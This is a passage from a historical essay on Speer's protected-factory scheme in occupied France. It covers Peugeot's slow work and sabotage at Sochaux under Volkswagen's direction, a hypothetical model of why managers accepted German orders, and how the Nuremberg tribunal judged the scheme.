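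Thoenissen's objection applies to much of what protected status did. As long as Sauckel had a fixed quota to fill in France, sparing a worker at one plant could mean taking one from another. Porsche's intervention made Peugeot's workers safer, but it did not necessarily reduce the number of Frenchmen sent to Germany by 400.

On 27 March 1943 Peugeot and Volkswagen signed an agreement under which Volkswagen would direct what Sochaux made, while Peugeot kept its ownership and ran its own finances. Volkswagen, which was Peugeot's customer, also promised to try to have Sochaux declared a protected plant as soon as possible. This was six months before the talks in Berlin. Lessmann does not say whether the status was granted. Armaments officials' notes from the second half of 1943 still list protection against transfers to Germany as something to consider, which suggests that Sochaux did not yet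 have it, or did not have it securely.

Volkswagen found other labor in the meantime. In May its representatives got 190 Moroccan prisoners of war from a camp at Vesoul, mostly for the foundry, and in September they offered Peugeot more prisoners.

Peugeot employed 8,450 people in the Doubs in 1942, 8,033 in 1943 and 6,400 in 1944. This decline suggests that it did not use protection to shelter large numbers of men from the draft inside its factories. Men who had received a call-up, or expected one, stopped coming to work and hid on remote farms, sometimes with the firm's help. Adding staff at Sochaux also became harder after British bombers wrecked several of its workshops in July 1943. Sauckel's complaint about protected plants that were nearly full and still hiring must have been about other firms.

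### Many orders, few deliveries

On 17 September 1943, the day Speer says he received Bichelonne in Berlin, the managers of Volkswagen and Peugeot met in Paris. Peugeot complained that Volkswagen kept changing its program and that the levies had taken most of its toolmakers. Anton Piëch, who ran Volkswagen's main plant, replied that Peugeot was trying to get out of an aircraft order, and threatened to have the factory closed.

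Volkswagen then asked for parts for the V-1 flying bomb, which it called "device 1114". Piëch described the device as an accessory for motor vehicles, and a colleague said that it was of no importance. Peugeot may already have known what it was, because the head of its press shop had stolen drawings of the V-1 while visiting Volkswagen in August, and the company's president, Jean-Pierre Peugeot, had them passed to a British agent. When a Peugeot director warned that the new work would halt all other production for months, Porsche told him that this was unimportant. The company was to stop everything else to get the aircraft parts and device 1114 started.

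Peugeot's record on some of its main parts orders was as follows:

| Order | When placed | Delivered by July 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks for a three-ton half-track | 1941 | About 1,100 pairs |
| Brake units for Klöckner-Humboldt-Deutz | From August 1941 | 12,000 |
| Cylinder heads for Volkswagen | Autumn 1941 | 1,000 out of 100,000 |
| Parts for a one-ton half-track | Accepted February 1943 | 2 percent |
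| Engine blocks and parts for Volkswagen's military car | May 1943 | None |
| Engine cowlings for the Ta 154 fighter | July 1943 | 0.5 percent |
| Parts for the V-1 | Discussed September 1943 | None, never started |

The firm did reasonably well with the simple parts it had agreed to make in 1941, when Germany was winning, but delivered almost nothing on the complicated orders of 1943. Those orders were harder to fill and came when managers had less reason to try, and it is difficult to say which mattered more. Only the V-1 parts came up as late as September 1943. In this case, at least, Speer's agreement brought Germany no new output.

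Peugeot wanted some German work in 1943. In February it said it was willing in principle to carry out any German order, but added that the plant was best suited to making Peugeot's own vehicles and spare parts. In late August it asked to build 1,000 extra two-ton trucks. German officials suspected that it was preparing for peace, and they were probably right. It could go on selling trucks after the war, and a truck factory was less likely to be bombed than one making aircraft parts. The orders Peugeot wanted would have kept its men employed, but Volkswagen cared more about other orders.

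### Slow work and sabotage at Sochaux

Peugeot was stalling well before anyone offered it the new protected status. From May 1942 it drew out negotiations over parts for the one-ton half-track. Thoenissen promised machine tools and 811 additional workers, mainly prisoners of war, but the firm did not take on the work until February 1943. That month, at a meeting held by Field Marshal Milch, someone complained that the French were playing the German programs at Peugeot off against one another.

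During 1943 managers found more inventive ways to delay production. They sent blueprints back and forth between Paris and Sochaux, reported some as lost and changed small details in others, which meant more letters. They also hid raw materials and moved casting molds to Bordeaux and back for invented reasons. Workers used poor tools, so that parts had to be reworked. For some months the delays in aircraft parts did not make the Germans suspicious, because they believed this kind of work was new to Peugeot. The company had in fact made aircraft engines and parts for the French air force in 1940. According to Jean-Pierre Peugeot, a bomber fuselage stood walled up in the factory throughout the occupation.

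Much of this detail comes from statements that Peugeot's managers made after the war, when the French state suspected the company of collaboration, so they had good reason to present every delay as deliberate. But German records also contain complaints of delay, and according to an American intelligence report of December 1944, the Germans had put Volkswagen in charge to overcome a French "go slow" policy. Peugeot did work slowly on purpose, though its managers may have exaggerated how much of the delay they caused.

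On the night of 15 July 1943, 150 British bombers attacked Peugeot's plant at Sochaux. Most of the bombs fell on houses and smaller businesses behind the plant, killing 125 people. But the raid also destroyed the machine shop and most of the foundry equipment, which Volkswagen had wanted most. Peugeot then took its time over rebuilding.

Since the early summer, Jean-Pierre Peugeot had been in touch with Harry Rée, an agent of the Special Operations Executive, the British sabotage organization. He lent Rée 100,000 francs and let Rée's group, which included Peugeot workers, choose the machines whose loss would do most to stop production. The historian M. R. D. Foot wrote that Rée had threatened another air raid if Peugeot refused. Rée was more guarded in his own account, and Lessmann leaves the question open. Peugeot would certainly have preferred a few well-placed explosives to another raid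 on a town full of the company's workers.

In late September 1943 arsonists burned 5,000 tires at the plant. On 5 November saboteurs blew up compressors in the forge. There were thirteen more attacks by mid-March, mostly on transformers and compressors that took weeks or months to replace. Almost all of this happened after Speer's promise to Bichelonne. Fewer workers were being sent to Germany by then, but that did not make the plant more productive.

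The Germans responded by guarding Sochaux, a plant with 6,400 workers. Between December and March they brought in guards, secret field police, a company to lay smoke screens and a French fire battalion, more than 800 men in total if all of them stayed. On 21 March 1944 the SD, the security service of the SS, arrested eight workers it considered slack. About half the workforce went on strike the next day, and the day after that the SD arrested several directors. It deported most of them, along with others arrested later, to the concentration camps at Dachau and Dora, where two of them died.

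The arrests stopped major sabotage and strikes until the Germans began to withdraw in September, but they did not raise output. So protection from Sauckel's recruiters, even where it held, did not protect against the SD, and a manager who sheltered his workers by prolonging work on German orders took a serious personal risk.

### Aircraft makers and Ford

The French aircraft industry was working entirely for Germany long before the agreement. According to *Working for the enemy*, a conference paper on French aircraft companies, Germany received everything the industry produced from July 1940 to August 1944. This came to 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines, about half of all French arms sales to Germany. The companies also did a great deal of repair work.

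Unlike Peugeot, these companies did not bargain for themselves. The French air ministry insisted on negotiating with the Germans for the whole industry, state-owned and private firms alike, arguing that this would preserve a French air force and a modern industry. But the factories mostly made light transport and liaison planes designed before the war, so Germany got useful aircraft without having to help France build modern ones. The ministry had more success with the design offices of five state-owned companies, which it moved to Cannes so that engineers could keep developing new prototypes and methods. This work benefited French industry after the war more than it did the German air force.

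Ford's French company, Ford SAF, supplied the German armed forces with trucks from 1940 until the Liberation. It later claimed to have built fewer than it could have. Imlay and Horn (2014), in *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II*, examine this claim and describe how the company thrived while dealing with French, German and American authorities at once. Low output alone would not prove the claim, since a firm could also fall short for lack of steel or skilled men. Peugeot's similar claim is easier to believe because German officials complained about the company at the time.

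### How much Germany received

On average, about half of French industrial production served German purposes during the occupation. Berger puts the share of France's resources as a whole that went to Germany at about a quarter. For vehicles, Lessmann gives figures by year, from which the shares here are calculated:

| Year | Vehicles built in France | Share for Germany | Trucks for Germany | Trucks built in Germany |
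|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 55,415 | 78% | 33,927 | 86,147 |
| 1942 | 43,006 | 91% | 35,621 | 80,512 |
| 1943 | 18,995 | 92% | 17,281 | 92,959 |
| 1944 (France to August) | 8,109 | 92% | 7,431 | 77,177 |

Germany took a growing share of an industry that was shrinking fast. French factories supplied 44 trucks for every 100 that Germany built itself in 1942, but only 19 in 1943. Monthly deliveries fell from an average of nearly 3,000 trucks in 1942 to about 1,440 in 1943 and 930 in the first eight months of 1944. If the protected factories had revived production, the 1944 figure should have been higher.

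At Nuremberg, Speer testified that he had failed to raise armaments output in France. He had reason to play down what he had got out of an occupied country, but he was clearly right about trucks. The scheme may still have helped, since truck deliveries might have fallen even faster if Sauckel had kept taking workers from the factories. Lessmann concludes that Germany could not have reached its high arms output in the last years of the war without French raw materials and metalworking.

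Germany's gain from the civilian production that Speer planned to transfer to France is harder to judge. A clothing workshop could start on a German order much sooner than Sochaux could tool up for a fighter, so some of these goods probably reached Germany. But the program had less than nine months before the Allies landed in Normandy. It also depended on closing German factories, which the party's regional leaders resisted.

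### Why output fell

The levies damaged production, especially by taking toolmakers. A car plant cannot start on a new part until toolmakers have made and fitted the tools for it, so losing about a hundred of them could hold up thousands of other workers. In the summer and autumn of 1943, armaments officials were urgently looking for 150 toolmakers for Sochaux. This damage was Speer's best argument against Sauckel, but sparing the remaining men did not bring back those who had already gone to Germany or into hiding.

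Bombing disrupted production at particular plants. The raid on Sochaux is a major reason Volkswagen never got its engine blocks, and Renault suffered a very destructive raid in April 1943. Power and transport problems are a less convincing explanation for Peugeot's poor results in 1943, because its supplies of electricity and parts broke down mainly in the spring and summer of 1944. These problems probably affected other firms earlier, because the Germans had already been closing French plants to save energy.

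German disorganization was another cause. In January 1943 Thoenissen's office admitted that Germany had been loading French industry with orders at random, hardly checking whether the factories could fill them. That August the armaments command in Besançon wrote that five months at Sochaux had been partly wasted because nobody could settle what Peugeot should make. It blamed Volkswagen for lacking a proper planning staff. Even full cooperation on the Ta 154 would have gained Germany little, because the glue ate into the aircraft's wooden airframe and the Germans canceled it in June 1944, two months after Sochaux had begun series production of its parts.

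Low effort probably explains more of Peugeot's delays than open sabotage does. Peugeot held up the half-track order for nine months in 1942 and early 1943, before the air raid and before saboteurs blew up a compressor. The main programs were already months behind when the serious explosions began in November 1943, and the sabotage then made it much harder to catch up. Lessmann adds that Peugeot's deliveries were not unusually bad by French standards, so other firms may have been just as slow, whether or not they had a British agent.

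Speer's promise eased only one of these obstacles, the fear of deportation. Managers and workers still had good reason to expect Germany to lose, and from the summer of 1943 German officials noted that Peugeot was counting on a quick end to the war.

The Germans began stripping the Sochaux plant in August 1944, even though it had been filling German orders. The front held nearby until November, which gave them time to finish, and they took more than 1,500 machines across the Rhine. By the time the Allies reached Montbéliard, the factory was completely empty. Radtke-Delacor counts the end of the occupation as one of the few periods when Germany no longer put production in France first.

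## Why did protecting employees make firms readier to supply Germany?

Peugeot delivered little on its German orders of 1943, but those orders could still be useful because a plant working for Germany had a claim to keep its employees. A manager might value that more than the profit. Speer's ministry wanted French workers to seek out such plants, as one of its officials admitted when Sauckel attacked the scheme.

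### "Like a suction pump"

On 1 March 1944, at the 54th conference of the Central Planning Board, Sauckel complained that the protected factories were "working like a suction pump". He said everyone in France and Italy knew that he could not touch a worker in one of them, so men were naturally pouring in. According to the minutes in the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project, he also complained that the number of these factories kept growing, especially in Belgium.

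The man who answered him accepted the comparison, saying, "That is just what they were meant to do." The plants were supposed to draw in workers until they were full and could work for Germany at capacity. The extract in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume II* does not name the speaker, but he was almost certainly Hans Kehrl, who ran the planning office in Speer's ministry. Kehrl spoke for Speer on French labor at this meeting, and the speaker called the man who had signed the German promise "my Minister". The date is certain, because the volume's list of contents gives it for the extract and so does the catalogue entry for Harvard Law School Library's *Shorthand Minutes of the 54th Conference of the Central Planning Board* (1944).

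Speer had already made the same argument when he first proposed the guarantee in July 1943, before he had any results to defend. That makes it less likely that Kehrl, who was defending his ministry against attack, was only claiming in hindsight that an awkward result had been intended.

### Hitler and the pressure of the levy

Hitler expected the threat of deportation to draw workers to the protected plants. According to a note by Speer, reproduced by the Mazal Library, in the first days of January 1944 Hitler suggested naming protected plants in France to induce the French to work there "just through the pressure of allocation of labor for Germany". On this view, Sauckel's levy could help Germany even when it deported nobody, since a man who took a protected job to escape it would still be working for Germany.

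Hitler wanted a "happy union" of Speer's policy of employing Frenchmen in France and Sauckel's policy of bringing them to Germany. His suggestion made the two policies depend on each other, because the protected plants would attract fewer people if Sauckel stopped taking workers from everywhere else.

A protected job would attract a worker only if he believed that recruiters might take him from his current job and that they would leave him alone in the new one.

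Speer recorded no objection to using the levy in this way. He told Hitler that Germany also needed more power to enforce its orders in France, or it would lose prestige and the allocation of French labor would fall into disorder. Speer wrote this for his own officials, two years before he had to defend himself in court, and it suggests he was less opposed to compulsion than he later claimed.

The scheme was a conditional exemption, which protected a firm's workers from deportation to Germany only while the firm kept supplying Germany. In 1943 a French firm could therefore make its staff safer by taking a German order. Germany's 1940 assurance to the Belgians had given firms no such incentive, because it applied whether or not they supplied Germany.

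At the March meeting, an armaments official named Schieber showed how easily the relief could end. Reporting on Italy, he said that workers there should not be left to "loaf about" for long once the Germans had no more work for them. He wanted them caught and sent to Germany.

Because the exemption belonged to the factory, its manager also had a reason to look for German work. Hitler and Kehrl were talking about workers, and neither mentioned how a manager might decide whether to accept an order.

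### A manager's calculation

A simple formula can show how this reason compares with the others. It is an illustration and does not come from any wartime document.

Suppose a firm has N workers. Without protection, it has a chance q of losing each of them to the levy, and its owner puts a value v on keeping each one. He expects a profit π from a German order. He also puts a cost c on supplying the enemy, which might include a bad conscience, the risk of an air raid or the prospect of a trial after the war. If the order brings complete protection, and refusing it brings no other penalty, he accepts when

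π + qNv > c

Suppose a firm has 200 workers, each worth 5,000 francs to the owner, and a levy would take one in ten. Protection is then worth 0.1 × 200 × 5,000, or 100,000 francs. If a German order brings a profit of 50,000 francs and the owner puts the cost of supplying Germany at 120,000, he would refuse it for the profit alone but accept it with protection, which raises the total benefit to 150,000 francs.

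Germany could have won the owner over by paying at least 70,000 francs more for the goods. But it also controlled the levy of workers. If it took one worker in five, protection would be worth 200,000 francs to him, and he would accept the order at any loss below 80,000 francs. Germany could therefore make its orders more attractive without paying more for them, by deporting more workers from firms that had no such orders.

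In practice the protection was incomplete. If a protected worker still has a chance r of being taken, the protection an order brings is worth only (q − r)Nv. Suppose recruiters take 10 percent of unprotected workers and 8 percent of protected ones. The owner then gains 20,000 francs' worth of protection instead of 100,000, and refuses the order. Peugeot was roughly in this position in 1942, when it lost several hundred men in a single day despite being a preferred plant.

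This also explains why Kehrl was so firm when Sauckel asked to comb out the protected factories. Sauckel might have found some workers there, but every man he took would have raised the remaining workers' estimate of r. Kehrl told him that the existence of the plants "cannot and may not be undermined". According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Milch, who chaired the meeting, testified in 1947 that he too had made no concessions to Sauckel on this point.

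The formula explains why a firm would accept an order, but it is much less useful for judging whether the firm would fill it. Once a firm was protected, its owner needed to deliver only enough to keep that status, so he might prefer a long, slow job to one that his workers could finish in a month.

Peugeot's record fits this, but French firms as a whole completed most of their German orders. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, reports that Germany placed orders worth about ten billion Reichsmarks with French industry in four years and that firms completed more than 60 percent of them. He considers this a high share because many orders came late, when bombing and shortages made production difficult. The figure includes work finished well before September 1943, so it does not show how hard protected firms were trying in 1944.

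### When other firms accept

One firm's decision also affects the others. Suppose Germany demands 100,000 workers from a region with one million, none of them protected. Recruiters have to take 10 percent. If half the workers then gain protection and the demand stays the same, recruiters have to take 20 percent of the rest.

| Workers protected | Workers unprotected | Share of the unprotected taken | Value of protection to the firm with 200 workers |
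|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 francs |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 200,000 francs |
| 750,000 | 250,000 | 40% | 400,000 francs |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 francs |

A second hypothetical owner expects the same profit of 50,000 francs but puts the cost of supplying Germany at 200,000. At first he refuses, because the order is worth only 150,000 to him in profit and protection. After half the region's workers have gained protection, the order is worth 250,000 to him, and he accepts. Its value has risen because his competitors have taken German work and their workers' share of the levy has fallen on his own workers, while his opinion of Germany and the German price have stayed the same.

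None of these owners has to wish the others harm. Each has made his own employees safer, although recruiters still take 100,000 people from the region. The owners might all have done better if they had refused together, but each would have had to trust the others not to save their own staff by quietly accepting an order.

The table assumes that recruiters can always fill the demand. If they instead find only 20,000 people among the 500,000 without protection, the chance of being taken falls to 4 percent. Protection is then worth only 40,000 francs to the first owner, who now refuses.

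A manager also loses employees who go into hiding to avoid being sent to Germany. If another 40,000 unprotected workers hide, his chance of losing each employee rises from 4 to 12 percent, and protection is worth 120,000 francs. A levy can therefore keep up the pressure on firms for a while after it has stopped sending many workers to Germany. But people hide because they expect recruiters to come. As more of them see the recruiters fail, fewer need to leave their jobs, and the value of protection falls.

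France was moving in this direction by early 1944, when only a few thousand workers a month were leaving for Germany. Sauckel nevertheless said in March that men were still pouring into the protected factories. He may have exaggerated to discredit the scheme. It is also quite possible that the men were responding more to what they feared than to what was happening, since Vichy had extended the STO to more age groups only a month before.

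Protection could also weaken the threat of deportation if it covered too many factories. If every factory in France had been protected, as Speer later claimed the agreement provided, recruiters would have had no industrial workers left to take, and an ordinary employer would have had no special reason to want German orders. Germany would then have had to give up the levy or break its promises. Combing out the factories, as Sauckel planned, meant breaking them. Hitler's version of the scheme could work only if many French workers remained unprotected.

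### Staff, workers and conscience

The formula gives every worker the same value, but a manager would have valued a toolmaker much more than a laborer he could replace in a week. Lemmes finds that employers wanted to keep their staff out of humanitarian concern, because skilled workers were scarce, or for both reasons. Outsiders usually cannot tell these motives apart, because an owner would have sent the armaments office the same letter whether he pitied his toolmakers or merely needed them.

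Protection also changed what employees wanted from their employer. Lemmes observes that French workers often refused to work in Germany but not to work for Germany. Many young men looked for jobs on the Organisation Todt's building sites in France because these kept them from being sent to Germany. A manager who turned down a German order in 1941 might have expected his workers to respect him for it, but by 1943 some of the same workers could have asked why he was putting them at risk of deportation.

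German customers also had an interest in keeping French workers in France. German building contractors depended on French subcontractors to finish on time, and Lemmes cites cases in which they stepped in to stop recruiters from taking the subcontractors' workers. Milch told his judges that in February 1943 he had proposed giving French factories German "sponsor firms", which would place more orders in France so that Germany would not have to move the workers. He was defending himself against charges over forced labor, and at the March 1944 meeting he had said that Frenchmen aged 18 to 23 ought to have been called up and sent to Germany. But Volkswagen did sponsor Peugeot in this way, and a French manager with such a customer had someone to speak for him to German officials.

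Protection also made profitable work for Germany easier to justify. An owner could say, often truthfully, that he was keeping French families together. The Vichy government had offered a similar excuse since 1940 by presenting economic cooperation as patriotic. Lemmes thinks this official approval encouraged hesitant owners and helped them defend their decisions inside and outside the firm. Such excuses could make an owner feel less guilty, which lowers c in the formula.

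An owner could use protecting his workers as an excuse whether or not it was his real reason. In December 1942 the Entreprise Générale de Travaux Publics, a French construction company, decided to send 200 of its workers to a lock-building site at Persenbeug on the Danube. According to Lemmes, no French company was obliged to work in the Reich. Other employers were trying to keep their workers at home, but this company was sending its workers abroad to work for Germany's war economy, so it could hardly have claimed to be protecting them from that.

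### Firms that were already supplying Germany

Many firms, including the Ford company that Imlay and Horn studied, took German orders well before anyone threatened their workers. Some were renewing old partnerships. German and French construction companies had worked together in the 1920s on projects through which Germany paid reparations, and Lemmes was struck by how many of these connections they revived during the war.

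When the risk of workers being deported was still close to zero, firms that needed customers and raw materials already had more to gain than to lose by supplying Germany. Protection from deportation therefore cannot explain their early decisions to do so.

But c changed between 1941 and 1943. In 1941, when most people expected Germany to dominate Europe, supplying it could look like sensible planning. By 1943 an owner had to consider what an Allied victory would mean for a company that had supplied Germany. A firm that had readily accepted German work at first might have started to withdraw, and protection gave it a reason to continue. So the scheme probably did more to keep existing suppliers than to find new ones.

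Firms could withdraw from German work. Lemmes found public works companies that had done a good deal of it in 1940 and 1941 but took no part in building the Atlantic Wall. In general, though, he thinks that firms found it harder to back out the longer they had been involved. Conditional exemption would have made it harder still. An owner who gave up his last German order in 1944 lost the income from it and also exposed everyone on his payroll to deportation, including people he had hired on the understanding that they would be safe.

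Work for the Germans was already linked to protection before the agreement of September 1943. In August and September 1942, the Germans set out to bring French public works firms into their building program and needed a list of suitable firms and what each could do. Lemmes notes that the French construction industry's official committee organized this list after the German plenipotentiary for construction had guaranteed that the firms and their staff would not be requisitioned for work in Germany. The Germans followed the same procedure in the southern zone in the spring of 1943.

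This was about the time of Vichy's first labor law. Almost as soon as French workers faced compulsion, a German office offered a French industry relief from it in exchange for cooperation, and the industry accepted. The guarantee may have been a formality, and the committee might have produced the list without it. But the offer suggests that the industry was already worried enough about losing workers for the promise to be worth making.

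German projects then grew from about half of the construction industry's turnover in 1942 to 80 percent in the first half of 1944. The guarantee was not the only cause of this growth. The Germans were also closing French building sites, which left many companies with no other work.

### The threat of seizure

The Germans could punish a firm in other ways. They could cut off its raw materials, fine it, close it or take its machines, and in rare cases they deported managers. An owner might therefore accept an order mainly to save his equipment. If he sees a chance s of losing a plant worth K to him, he accepts when

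π + qNv + sK > c

If a firm has a plant worth two million francs and a 5 percent chance of losing it, the threat of seizure adds another 100,000 francs to the incentive to accept. Protection was worth the same amount to the firm with 200 workers at the start. If that firm accepted, nobody could tell from the decision alone whether the owner wanted to protect his workers or his machinery.

Lemmes gives examples where the threat of seizure clearly mattered. Two subsidiaries of the builder Campenon Bernard had been working in the harbor at Brest since 1935. When the German navy took over the site, the subsidiaries faced requisition and carried on working. French naval officials encouraged this because they wanted the firms to save their equipment and staff. Sainrapt et Brice, another construction company, seems to have started working for the German navy in 1941 partly because it feared for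 its equipment.

Even so, refusal was often less dangerous than this suggests. Lemmes finds that French firms faced no sanctions for turning down offers from German construction firms, and that Campenon Bernard and Sainrapt et Brice could choose among them. Fougerolle and Hersent survived without much German work, but had to cut back heavily. These were established companies with skills and equipment that the Germans valued. A small workshop might have been easier to close. A factory that had already signed a contract was also in a weaker position than one still considering an offer. Peugeot, for example, was already under contract when Volkswagen's Piëch threatened to shut it down.

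The levy of workers was probably a more practical everyday threat than closure. Taking 20 workers from a factory gave Germany those workers and let the factory keep running, whereas closing it meant losing its output and finding people to run the machines elsewhere. Lemmes argues that force alone would not have produced what Germany needed, because Germany relied on the cooperation of French managers and technicians.

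### What "willing" means

Lemmes reserves the word "collaboration" for cooperation that was at least partly chosen, meaning that the firm had some alternative and did more than it needed to in order to survive under the occupation. By this definition, a German threat to a firm's workers does not settle whether the firm took an order willingly. That also depends on how bad its alternatives were and how much further it went than it had to.

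French historians often distinguish three motives for business collaboration: sympathy with Germany's political aims, profit, and the company's survival. The formula separates them fairly well. An owner who sympathized with Germany would have little or no objection to supplying it. An owner seeking profit would accept if the price was high enough, whether or not his workers were in danger. An owner concerned with survival might reject Germany's politics and find the price too low, but still accept in order to keep his staff and plant.

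The motives of real firms are harder to separate. The construction firm Sainrapt et Brice earned 40 percent of its turnover from German work between 1940 and 1944, a modest share for its industry. Historians nevertheless often treat it as a model of ideological collaboration, and its head, Louis-Pierre Brice, did admire Germany. The firm attracted more suspicion because it worked inside Germany, and because Brice patented a technical process there and tested it with the German navy and the electrical company Siemens. He did not need to do any of this to keep his employees in France. He also hoped to build a lasting business with Germany, which he expected to dominate the industry.

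Bokelmann (1997), reviewing *La vie des entreprises sous l'Occupation*, a collection of studies of French companies, puts more weight on necessity. She concludes that in many cases business and human needs led firms to cooperate more than ideology did, and that German orders helped the company and the people who depended on it survive. This is plausible for a firm with no other customers. It is less convincing for the many construction companies founded during the war just to profit from German projects, since they had no existing staff or business to protect. Some had no machines or expertise and only recruited workers and rented them to the Organisation Todt.

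A firm could be willing in a limited sense. Its owner preferred accepting a German order to refusing it, and might even have sought one, but only because of the levy. The first owner in the example above is in this position. He makes a real choice, and a manager who asks for protected status is doing more than obeying. But Germany has shaped the choice by threatening to take workers he wants to keep, so his acceptance is little evidence of what he would do without the threat.

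Lemmes reaches a similar view of French business in general. He thinks firms cooperated mainly because Germany created conditions in which they saw cooperation as in their own interest, and less because of direct force or political commitment. Conditional exemption was especially effective at this, because it let an owner pursue his interest while doing something that his workers and government approved of and that he often believed was right.

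How a firm carried out the work is often better evidence of its attitude than the fact that it accepted the work. The Germans supervised building sites loosely, and Lemmes finds that companies had considerable freedom to decide how fast and how well they worked, how they treated workers and whether they hid men who had evaded the STO. They could use this freedom to help or hinder the Germans. Jacques Foccart, later a close associate of de Gaulle, was still doing business with the Organisation Todt when he began organizing a resistance network in the autumn of 1943. He then went underground and became a Resistance leader in Normandy.

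## Did keeping workers at home excuse the scheme after the war?

Factory owners had justified working for Germany by saying that it kept their employees in France. Speer made much the same argument in his own defense at Nuremberg, where he and Sauckel were charged with deporting foreign workers, among other crimes. His lawyer, Hans Flächsner, presented the protected factories as proof that Speer had tried to end deportation from the West.

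### "Efficiency, not of legality"

Flächsner questioned Speer about the factories on 20 June 1946. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, he wanted to establish that most of Speer's foreign armaments workers had come from the West, so that Speer was giving up labor for Germany by leaving workers there. The presiding judge, Sir Geoffrey Lawrence, asked what difference it made if Speer had wanted to stop workers from coming to Germany.

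Flächsner answered that the date mattered because the workers had largely been volunteers before Speer changed his policy. By this account, Speer had accepted people while they were willing and tried to leave them at home once they were not. Lawrence agreed that it would be extremely material if they had all been volunteers, but said Flächsner was offering no evidence of it.

Speer had already undermined this timetable. In October 1945 he told his interrogators he knew that foreign workers had stopped coming voluntarily by September 1942 at the latest. He had gone along with it because he saw no other way to get enough labor. Flächsner himself repeated the admission in his closing speech, which is in the official trial record held by Louisiana State University. Speer therefore knowingly took conscripts for about a year before he made his agreement with Bichelonne.

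When Flächsner turned to the plan for moving consumer production to France, Lawrence lost patience. He said the Tribunal cared only whether the plan was legal, not whether it was a good one. Leaving Frenchmen in France and putting Germans into armaments was a question "of efficiency, not of legality". The prosecution's suggestion, he said, was that forcing the French to work at home was "just as illegal" as taking them to Germany and forcing them to work there. He was putting this to counsel as an objection, not giving a ruling. Flächsner began to reply, and Lawrence called a recess.

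Afterwards Flächsner read from a French report that found the quarrel between Speer and Sauckel had made it easier to resist deportation. Lawrence told him that he had already proved this three or four times. The judges seem to have accepted quite early that the factories had kept people at home, but they doubted that this made the system lawful.

### Flächsner's answer

Flächsner dealt with the objection in his closing speech on 23 July. He distinguished deportation for forced labor from forced labor itself. The factories had reduced deportation, so he had to defend only the work that people did in France, and he argued as follows:

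1. The French government had introduced compulsory labor by its own decree.
2. That government was lawful. Countries not yet in the war had kept diplomatic relations with it.
3. German pressure did not make its agreements void, because every peace treaty reflects the unequal power of the two sides.
4. A French factory could therefore employ conscripts and also accept German orders.

He concluded that Speer had met Germany's economic needs in a "legally unobjectionable" way.

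The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is weak. A defeated country may well sign a harsh treaty, but Germany was still occupying France and helping to write the laws that Flächsner called French. De Taillac finds that French officials and the occupiers drafted the labor measures of February 1943 together, two days before publication.

The argument also failed to cover Belgium and the Netherlands. Flächsner conceded that their governments had left and that the Germans had issued the labor decrees there. He referred the judges to the speech of Seyss-Inquart's lawyer, who had argued that special rules applied. But Speer had testified that both countries had protected factories, and the defense could not cite a national government's decree to justify conscripting workers into them.

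Article 52 of the Hague rules on land warfare was another difficulty. As Flächsner summarized it, an occupier may demand services only for the needs of its occupying forces, and may not make people take part in military action against their own country. The German army in France did not need shoes made for civilians in Germany. Flächsner argued that total economic war had made the rules outdated and put Germany in a state of emergency. Lawrence asked whether any states had said since 1918 that the rules no longer applied, and Flächsner admitted that none had.

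Flächsner also wanted to show that the protected factories had not made weapons. He cited Berck, a colleague of Sauckel's, who had found that 20 percent of their output went to the French economy. Flächsner reasoned that Germany would hardly have left weapons in French hands. But this is weak evidence about the other 80 percent, most of which presumably went to Germany.

The prosecution had produced Sauckel's note of the January 1943 telephone call in which Speer passed on Hitler's permission for harsher recruiting. Flächsner replied that Hitler's minutes from those days also recorded an order to Speer about controlling French armaments, which Speer had used as a pretext for creating the protected factories. Perhaps he did, but more than eight months of levies passed between the order and the talks with Bichelonne.

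Finally, Flächsner told the judges that it did not matter whether Speer had acted from expediency or because he thought deportation illegal. He argued that only the result counted, and that transfers to Germany had practically stopped.

### The judgment

The judges rejected the legal argument. In the text reproduced by PHDN, a French history website, they accepted that the protected factories had shielded workers from deportation. They called the system "somewhat less inhumane than deportation to Germany" but "still illegal".

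The judges did not explain why. They noted that the factories made goods for shipment to Germany, so they may have had Article 52 in mind. They also did not ask how many of the workers had been forced, and how many had kept their old jobs or chosen the factory themselves. Lawrence's remark in June had begun with "if they were forced", and whether they were could have mattered a good deal in judging a single factory. It mattered less for Speer, because the judges had plenty of other evidence against him.

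Some of the evidence contradicted the claim that Speer had always wanted German workers first. At a Central Planning Board meeting in April 1943, he flatly refused to use Germans to fill a labor shortage in the coal mines and discussed getting Russians. In August 1942, Sauckel had received instructions to find him another million Russians. Speer also admitted using compulsory labor to staff the Organisation Todt, and he used concentration camp prisoners in industry.

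According to Harvard Law School's transcript, Speer testified that the Central Planning Board never planned labor and had discussed it at only three or four meetings. But the judges found, according to PHDN, that Speer had claimed that the Board had the right to instruct Sauckel to supply workers, and had got his way over Sauckel's objections. So the system from which Speer protected French workers was partly filling his own requests for labor.

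They also found that the protected factories had played only a small part in the slave labor program. The factories therefore could not account for much of Speer's guilt, but sparing some workers in the West also did little to offset a program that had taken millions of people. Many of them came from the Soviet Union and Poland, where Speer had offered nobody a comparable way to avoid deportation.

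In mitigation, the judges recognized that the protected factories "did keep many laborers in their homes". In the same sentence, which PHDN also reproduces, they praised Speer's courage in telling Hitler that the war was lost and in trying to prevent the destruction of factories in Germany and the occupied countries. They also said that he had sabotaged Hitler's orders at considerable personal risk. They did not mention courage or risk in connection with the protected factories, and credited him only with their effect.

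The Tribunal convicted both Speer and Sauckel of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and acquitted Speer of conspiracy and crimes against peace. It sentenced Speer to 20 years in prison on 1 October 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Reading of the Judgement Against Albert Speer*. It sentenced Sauckel to death by hanging, according to TimeGhost's *The Nuremberg Trial*, a copy of the trial record.

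The difference between Speer's and Sauckel's sentences does not show how much the protected factories helped Speer. Sauckel had run the deportations, and Speer had several points in his favor, but the judges did not say how much weight they gave each one. The factories probably helped him somewhat, though his refusal to carry out Hitler's demolition orders may well have helped him more.

### Ministers and officials in France

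Bichelonne, who had made the agreement for the French side, died in December 1944, so no court heard his account of it. De Taillac records that at the end of 1943 Bichelonne removed Eugène Chaillé, an inspector general of labor who had been protecting officials threatened with arrest. If Bichelonne was using the agreement to shield as many people as he could, one might have expected him to keep Chaillé.

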